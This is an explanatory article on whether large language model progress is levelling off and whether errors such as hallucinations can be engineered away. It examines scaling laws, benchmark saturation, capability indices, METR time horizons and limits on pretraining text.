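# Whether AI progress is levelling off, and whether AI errors can be engineered away

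## What do the two claims say, and what terms do they rest on?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one piece at a time by predicting what should follow the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them, as does most of what newspapers now call "AI". Their makers have spent enormous sums on improving them, but the programs still make mistakes, some of them elementary. Critics often make two claims together. The first is that the gains in capability are levelling off. The second is that the errors are inherent in the technology and cannot be engineered away.

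Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known of these critics, presented the two claims together in an essay for Fortune (2025). Marcus wrote that adding computing power and data no longer brought the huge returns it once had. The essay also listed errors, including a chatbot's confident report of a nonexistent magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, on 10 February.

Whether either claim is right depends on which version of it a person means, and the versions are hard to tell apart without some idea of how a language model is made.

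### From raw text to a working agent

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. In **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the model over a very large body of data and, at each position, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the update raises that probability and lowers the others. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to work things out, since all of these help with prediction. Researchers track the improvement by log-perplexity, the average penalty for failing to predict unseen text. "Scaling",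 in its older sense, means pretraining a larger model on more text with more computing power.

The result is a **base model**, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, like those on an exam page.

Further training makes the model useful. Some of it uses examples of good answers, but the part that matters most here is **reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes the variant behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. The program generates a group of answers and compares them against fixed rules, so it needs no separate critic model. If the model makes sixteen attempts at a maths problem and four reach the right number, the update makes those four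 texts more probable and the other twelve less probable. Nobody has to write out a correct solution, but a person or program must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and for much human work no quick check exists.

A **reasoning model** is one that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) dates explicit training of this kind to OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024. The working uses computing time on every question, so a company can improve a model's answers after training has ended by letting it work for longer. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that improvements now come increasingly from the stages after pretraining.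 That shift matters a good deal to the claim that AI progress is levelling off.

An **agent** is a language model that acts over many steps. Software gives the model a goal, carries out each action the model selects (such as opening a file, running a program or clicking a button) and returns the result as text, which the model uses to select its next action. Stanford HAI reports that agents' success rate on OSWorld, a set of tasks on ordinary computers, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. Agents still failed about one attempt in three.

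OSWorld is a **benchmark**, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are scored from 0 to 100%, so scores must eventually flatten even if models keep improving. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Scores levelling off near the top of an old benchmark are therefore no evidence that progress has stopped.

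The last term is **hallucination**, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The Billings earthquake is an example. AI systems also make other kinds of errors, such as deleting the wrong file or misreading a picture. In tests that Stanford HAI reports, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, although a Google model had reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. People who say that AI errors are permanent sometimes mean only hallucinations and sometimes mean all errors. Evidence about hallucinations does not necessarily apply to other errors.

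### What "levelling off" might mean

The mildest version of the levelling-off claim is that AI progress is slowing. A model family that gained twenty points on some scale last year and twelve this year fits this description, even though it is still improving.

Diminishing returns are a separate matter. Strictly, the term means that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. Marcus applied it to language models in an interview with Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. Progress can continue even when returns diminish. Suppose a score rises by ten points whenever computing power doubles. Starting from one unit of computing, the first ten points take one extra unit, the next ten take two, and the next ten take four. Each extra unit adds less and less, but the score keeps rising as long as computing power keeps doubling. Emberson estimates, in *Global AI computing capacity is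 doubling every 7 months*, that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 1.7 doublings a year. If the computing power behind the leading model grew at the same rate, the score in this example would rise steadily, by about 17 points a year.

Such growth ends when the money runs out. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports Marcus's view that the race for ever more computing power will eventually stall because it needs so much capital. This forecast is as much about investors as about technology, so evidence on how models learn cannot settle it alone.

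A third possibility is that one method has stopped yielding much improvement. According to Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, companies kept enlarging their models after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but gained less from doing so. They then turned to the training that follows pretraining, where the gains were real but narrower. A person can accept this account and still hold that overall capability is rising fast because of reinforcement learning. Whether overall progress also levels off depends on how long the replacement methods keep working.

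Another version of the claim is that there is no growth, or that growth is dying away. Only this version should be called a plateau, meaning a lasting fall in the rate of improvement towards zero, on a scale that has no ceiling of its own. This view was briefly prominent after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, wrote that progress was "slowing down to a crawl" and relayed Marcus's opinion that AI did not seem to be getting much better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that forecasters with strong track records, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. This is strong evidence against "no growth" but much weaker evidence against the other versions,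 because progress can exceed forecasts and still cost more each year, or come from a different method than before.

People in this debate often offer evidence for one of the milder versions of a claim, then draw a conclusion that follows only from the strongest version.

### What "cannot be removed" might mean

Taken literally, the second claim is that the number of errors will never be exactly zero. Even AI's strongest advocates concede that hallucinations may be impossible to eliminate, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). In the same article, Marcus recalls that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet any sum that hallucinations would disappear within three months. Marcus proposed $100,000, and Hoffman did not take the bet. On the literal reading, Marcus was bound to win, because a single falsehood in a billion answers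 would have been enough. But the literal claim is so easy to satisfy that it is true of nearly every machine and every human expert, and few practical decisions depend on it.

More often people mean that errors will never be rare enough for some particular use. This version needs a threshold, which changes with the job. Someone drafting a party invitation can tolerate one error in twenty answers, but a pharmacist cannot. Long tasks require very low error rates at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent failures and no chance to repair them, completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Stanford HAI found scores of 60 to 90% on tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, and described fields that require high reliability as still a great challenge. Those scores show that the work is unfinished, but they aren't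 evidence that errors can never become rare enough. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) adds a financial version of the claim. He allows that models may be getting more reliable but doubts that they will do so fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

The claim can also be that errors do not fall as models become more capable. In principle, this is fairly easy to test by putting the same questions to successive generations of models and counting the errors. The International AI Safety Report's press release, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, suggests otherwise for hallucinations, which it lists among the failures that have become less common. They may still be far too common for use in a hospital, so this finding does not refute the version of the claim about particular uses.

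The claim that AI errors cannot be engineered away may be about a language model alone or about a system that combines one with a verifier, meaning any procedure that checks the output independently. Such a system may be right where the model alone is wrong. Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, calls reliable, trustworthy AI "surely achievable", though perhaps not without going back to the drawing board. On that view, the errors are built into the present method, and AI that used a different method could be free of them.

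### Why either claim can be true without the other

On a fixed test with right and wrong answers, the two claims look like one, because a score stuck at 80% means an error rate stuck at 20%. This is probably why people often make them together. But the score no longer determines the error rate if a model may decline to answer. Suppose two models each face a hundred questions. The first answers 80 correctly and says it does not know the other 20, while the second answers 90 correctly and gets 10 wrong. The second is more capable, but it is also the only one that has stated anything false. Errors can also persist as models improve because people generally give better models harder work, so the models still fail at the hardest new tasks even after they stop failing at the old ones.

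Older technologies fill all four combinations. Pocket calculators stopped getting better at arithmetic decades ago, and within the digits they display they practically never err, so capability has levelled off and the errors are gone. Weather forecasts have improved for decades and go on improving, yet the atmosphere magnifies tiny uncertainties and some forecasts will always be wrong. Both claims hold for someone who calls the toss of a fair coin, who is right half the time and can never do better. Neither holds for data links, which keep getting faster while error-correcting codes make corrupted messages as rare as the designer will pay for. (Rare, but not impossible: on the literal reading of the second claim the data link would have to move in with the weather forecast.)

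### Who holds what

Marcus comes closest to holding both claims, though he limits them to language models rather than every possible AI. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, instead argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI does far less in real work than forecasts built on benchmarks imply. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects very rapid progress and rejects only a runaway explosion. The panel of AI100, a Stanford study that reports every five years, holds that scaling is running into limits of data and computing power (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the panel's twelve members, who worked under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Ge and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, consider an S-curve, which rises fast and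 then flattens, at least as plausible as unbroken exponential growth.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, mostly reject the claim that AI capability is levelling off. OpenAI's Noam Brown has called the ability of models to do AI research the company's top priority, according to a post reproduced with Naam's essay on the intelligence explosion. Anthropic expects soon to reach a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, according to Naam, who is somewhat irritated by how little data the company has published. Both companies sell the models they are assessing. Todd, who is outside both companies, agrees with them and maintains that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation per answer and agent software have all kept working.

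Much of the data in this debate comes from two organisations, Epoch AI and METR. Epoch AI publishes a capability index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR, a research non-profit, is known for its chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. Even *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of that chart, treats METR's work as a key source of guidance on how fast AI is advancing.

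## How is improvement by learning measured?

Arguments about whether AI is levelling off nearly always rest on one of four measures: how well a model predicts text, its score on a single benchmark, its score on an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks it can complete. The same series of models can show slowing, linear or exponential improvement depending on the measure, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

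### Log-perplexity and scaling laws

Pretraining directly reduces log-perplexity, so this measure comes closest to tracking learning itself. Log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average penalty for a model's predictions of each fragment of unseen text. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next fragment. If that fragment is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. The penalty would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

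In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a regular curve as models grow, over many orders of magnitude. Researchers call the fitted formula for such a curve a scaling law. Its usual form, for a model trained with an amount of computing power C, is

L = E + A · C^(−a)

where L is the loss and E, A and a are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much computing power went into training. Text is partly unpredictable: no reader can know for certain whether the next word in a novel will be "Tuesday" or "Thursday". The second term is the reducible loss. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) obtains it by subtracting the fitted floor from the measured loss.

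Suppose a is 0.05. Ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% cut. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% from what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times as much. These diminishing returns follow from the law at every model size, so they are not a sign that scaling has broken down.

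An exponent of 0.05 is a pessimistic choice, though. A survey of published values in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a fit that works out at 0.048, but that fit treats the whole loss as a power of computing, with no separate floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did separate the floor, and used a more detailed formula:

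L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments in training. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives the fitted exponents as 0.34 and 0.28. If a developer splits computing power optimally between size and text, these combine to make *a* about 0.15. Ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power instead of a million. Anyone who quotes an exponent as proof that scaling is hopeless or takes little computing power should say which kind of fit it came from.

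Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the earlier advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. For ten times as much computing, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Kaplan's team had used one fixed schedule for how training adjustments shrink over time, and had judged shorter training runs by the losses partway through longer ones. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which biased the advice towards larger models.

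To test their recommendation, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion fragments of text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments. Chinchilla used the same computing power and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Better use of the same computing power produced a large improvement, so a curve fitted under one training recipe does not set a limit on what the method can do.

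It is less certain how far the curves can be extrapolated. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large models poorly, and does worse as the gap in computing power widens. The floor is particularly hard to estimate. *Predict before you train* fitted the same formula to models of particle physics data and could not distinguish the floor from zero, although theory requires it to be positive. Claims that language models have nearly exhausted their reducible loss depend on the value of the floor.

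Small falls in the loss can bring large gains in ability. Most fragments of a text are easy to predict, and all the difficulty may lie in a few. Suppose a worked solution has 1,000 fragments, of which ten are hard steps and 990 are routine. If training raises the model's chance of getting each hard step right from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.022, perhaps 1% of the total. But the chance of getting all ten right rises from one in ten billion to about 35%. The loss can also fall without anybody noticing a benefit, for example when a model gets better at predicting web-page footers.

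Losses can rarely be compared across companies, because each company uses its own test text and its own way of cutting text into fragments. Commercial choices can also raise a model's loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run. These models have a higher loss than the same computing power could have achieved, but this doesn't mean the method is failing. The biggest limitation is that the measure applies to pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

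### Accuracy on one benchmark

A benchmark score is easier to understand than a loss, and easier to misread. Suppose that a model's expected score depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty through a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

If ability rises by exactly one unit a year, starting level with the test, the scores are these:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year before |
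|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

A plot of the scores would give the impression that progress stalled in year 3. It would also understate progress in the early years, when ability was far below the difficulty of the test and each unit of ability added only two or three points. Counting right answers for each wrong one partly corrects this. That ratio goes 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20, 55, multiplying by about 2.7 each year. Near the top, however, the ratio depends on a handful of questions, some of which may be marked with a wrong answer. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had automated checks that rejected working solutions.

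Curves fitted to these scores can be misleading too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted S-shaped curves to the best scores over time on several benchmarks. The estimated ceiling was 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, it was 104%, which no model can score. Each fit used ten data points or fewer.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation across 60 text benchmarks, most of them drawn from developers' reports and much-cited papers. For each benchmark, they calculated R by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated.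 The share was 43% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% among benchmarks more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index counts a test's questions. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 1,000 counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is 0.94, or very high saturation. If all 1,000 questions are counted, the same scores give 0.13, or low saturation. When the researchers counted every question across their sample, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category. Their finding that bigger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean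 less uncertainty.

Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests compiled by experts were less saturated than other tests of a similar age.

The study's distinction between saturation and stagnation is its most useful part for the levelling-off debate. The top models have similar scores in both cases, near the maximum under saturation but well below it, perhaps at 30%, under stagnation. A new kind of model may spread stagnated scores out again. The index measures only how close the scores are, so a high value could mean either. Stagnation at a low score would be much better evidence for a plateau than saturation, provided that it lasted and that the test was sound.

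Scoring rules can also create apparent jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps in the abilities of language models came from all-or-nothing marking. If a model doing sums with five-digit answers gets credit only when every digit is right, its score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90% as its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%. Partial credit would have shown a much more gradual rise. Sudden jumps and plateaus on a benchmark are therefore both weak evidence of whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

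### Capability indices

Since every benchmark eventually runs out of room, researchers have looked for ways to join old tests to new ones. They borrowed the solution from educational testing, where pupils in different years sit different papers. Item-response theory is a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

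score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve from the previous section, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Models that took more than one test link the tests on a common scale. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy test, which puts the model level with the test. A second model scores 95% on the easy test, which puts it three units above that test, and 12% on a hard test, which puts the hard test two units above the second model. A new model then scores 50% on the hard test. This puts it five units above the old model, although the two never took the same test. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks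 at once, using 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of all possible pairings. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

Epoch AI, which worked with Google DeepMind researchers on that paper, publishes a continually updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model rather than a single best guess. Benchmarks differ considerably in how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same progress would look more sudden on ARC-AGI.

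An index of this kind has no maximum and can compare models released many years apart. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so if the index rises in a straight line over time, that trend is not simply a result of assumptions in the calculation.

Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Neither does multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

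That last assurance rests on the choice of the logistic curve, and the scores alone cannot confirm it. Replace each capability C with X = e^C and each difficulty D with Y = e^D, and the formula becomes

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

This relabelling leaves every predicted score unchanged, but a model series that gained one unit a year on the old scale now multiplies its capability by 2.7 every year. The straight line has become an exponential, and no experiment on these benchmarks could show which shape is the real one. Under any such relabelling, a better model stays better and a flat line stays flat. The index can therefore provide good evidence on whether progress has stopped, but a claim that progress has only slowed needs a further argument for using that particular scale.

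A single number may also not be enough. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Krakauer measured how much of the variation between models a single common factor could explain on four benchmarks. It explained 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% for models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Models' abilities may be becoming less correlated, but the later group had only four models, and 64% is still above the 40–60% that common factors typically explain in human test results. The index also inherits the faults of the tests behind it. If companies train specifically for popular benchmarks, their models will look more capable than they are.

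### Time horizons

METR's measure uses easily understood units, minutes and hours of human work, and closely tracks the index. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line function of their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so the two trends are not separate findings about the shape of progress.

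METR calculates the horizon in two stages. In the first, it times people doing the tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, that take from a second to 30 hours. METR typically has about four skilled people attempt a task under time pressure, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

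In the second stage, each AI attempts each task, around eight times in Epoch AI's account, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit gives two numbers for each AI. The first, h, is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The second, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 and 12 minutes when β is 0.6.

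The horizon is the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, as Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explained in a January 2026 note for METR. People often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended, but the AI usually finishes much sooner. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. When METR applied the method to computer tasks that depend on vision, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that the people who set the official task times generally know less about a task than someone who does such work every day, so those times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

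The measure provides little evidence on the claim that errors can never become rare enough. Kwa writes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, and that METR cannot estimate a 99% horizon with its present tasks. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

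Even at 50%, the uncertainty is large. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Newer models are harder to measure because they succeed at most of the suite, leaving few long tasks to show where they fail. The essay *How to game the METR plot* reports that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes because its failures on every two-to-four-hour task pulled the curve down.

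A March 2026 note by METR's Alexander Barry examines how far the results depend on the choice of curve. In one test, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. This made the record strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless errors there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

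Barry also found that the human times are noisy. A single person's time is within a factor of about three of the true length in 80% of cases, and an expert's estimate is within a factor of four. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the leading models by around 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. The choice of tasks matters even more. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can sway the result.

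Kwa argues that the trend is more reliable than any single point, because the horizons in METR's data span a factor of thousands and an error of a factor of two in one of them hardly alters the long-run slope. This is a good argument for the whole period since 2019, but it is weaker for the past year or two, the period in dispute, because the times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates. METR (2026) reports that when it updated its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that the old and new versions share 155 tasks, so they cannot serve as independent checks on each other.

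A tenfold increase in minutes may not always represent the same improvement. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AIs, they estimated how difficulty depends on time, requiring only that longer tasks not be easier on average. The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 25-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

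To check that this was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian left some families of tasks out of the calculation and then predicted the results on them. Their models did better than the straight-line version on all twelve scores they used. Most of the gain came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest recent AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The reanalysis does not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, and it offers some support for reading the chart as a record of ability. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each AI's underlying ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The straight-line assumption apparently made METR's figures behave like ability scores, even where the labels in minutes were wrong.

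The tasks run no longer than 30 hours, so the shape of the curve beyond that point is unknown. If the curve flattens again there, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability, while a steep stretch would make real progress look like a slowdown.

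## Has pretraining stopped paying off?

Since 2022, people have said several times that pretraining is no longer useful. Until recently, outsiders could judge those claims only by finished products, which also reflect everything done after pretraining. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the log-perplexity of their base models, which is the quantity that pretraining directly reduces, so anyone can now check the claims against it.

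### What critics predicted and what followed

Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in Nautilus magazine in March 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. Marcus argued that scaling laws are only regularities that hold over the range people have tested, and suggested that the field might already be close to diminishing returns. He thought that larger models were becoming more fluent but not more truthful, and that the remedy was to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

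GPT-4 came out a year later. OpenAI reported that it scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5, and the company's newly published figures show log-perplexity falling from about 0.99 to 0.91 between the two models. Progress had continued past the point where Marcus placed the wall. The complaint about truthfulness has held up better, but it concerns errors rather than the pace of improvement.

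In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's forthcoming large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal hopes and that Anthropic was behind schedule with its largest Claude model. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that "there is no wall".

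These stories were mostly about models that already existed, but they implied that Orion would disappoint, and it did. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and described it as its largest model. Developers paid thirty times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Less than two months after the release, OpenAI told them it would withdraw the model from its API.

AI as a whole did not slow down, though many readers also took the stories to mean that it soon would. Epoch AI dates a faster trend in its capability index to early 2024, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this was about when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

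OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but the model's cool reception led to that month's "peak AI" articles. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* gave a more careful assessment. It argued that GPT-5 probably did not rest on a substantially better base model and that pretraining seemed to be yielding weaker returns than before. It also found that progress on long software tasks was on trend or somewhat above it, and took this as a reason to expect fairly fast progress to continue.

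The figures published in 2026 support that reading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Somebody who said in December 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had been nearly stuck since early 2023 would have been right, though without the data to prove it. They would have been wrong to assume that it would stay stuck.

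### Why pretraining might run out

The simplest reason to expect a limit is that people have written only so much text. In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as researchers then knew it would end, because "we have but one internet." The best-known estimate of when the text will run out comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2024 they put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They expected language models to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained small models on very large amounts of text.

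How soon the text runs out depends heavily on how much of it developers use per parameter. Chinchilla learned from 20 fragments of text for each of its parameters. At that ratio, a model that used all 300 trillion fragments would have 15 trillion parameters. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment, so training this model would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, more than a thousand times what outsiders estimate for GPT-4. But developers now use more text per parameter, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the ratio at up to 100 times Chinchilla's. At 2,000 fragments per parameter, a model with only 150 billion parameters would use up the whole stock, and training it would take 2.7 × 10^26 operations, which the leading companies can afford. The shortage is therefore partly a result of commercial choices. A company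 that ran out of text could return to larger models, although its customers would have to pay more to use them.

Developers can also reuse the text they already have. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. Companies also pay experts to write new material, and they train models on synthetic text, which is text produced by other models.

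How much this matters depends on how far pretraining has relied on better text, which Patel and Han tried to measure. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because log-perplexity would have favoured models whose training text resembled the test text. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

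The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion fragments, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 the public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained filters to recognise pages that would improve a model. Researchers can't easily repeat that improvement, because there is no second source of text comparable to the web and a fixed collection can only be cleaned so many times.

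But their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that a leading model might use. Small models have little capacity to spare for junk, so they benefit most from careful selection. Patel and Han suspect that large models do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that a developer must train on it dozens of times. If so, text selection has contributed less to leading models than their figures suggest.

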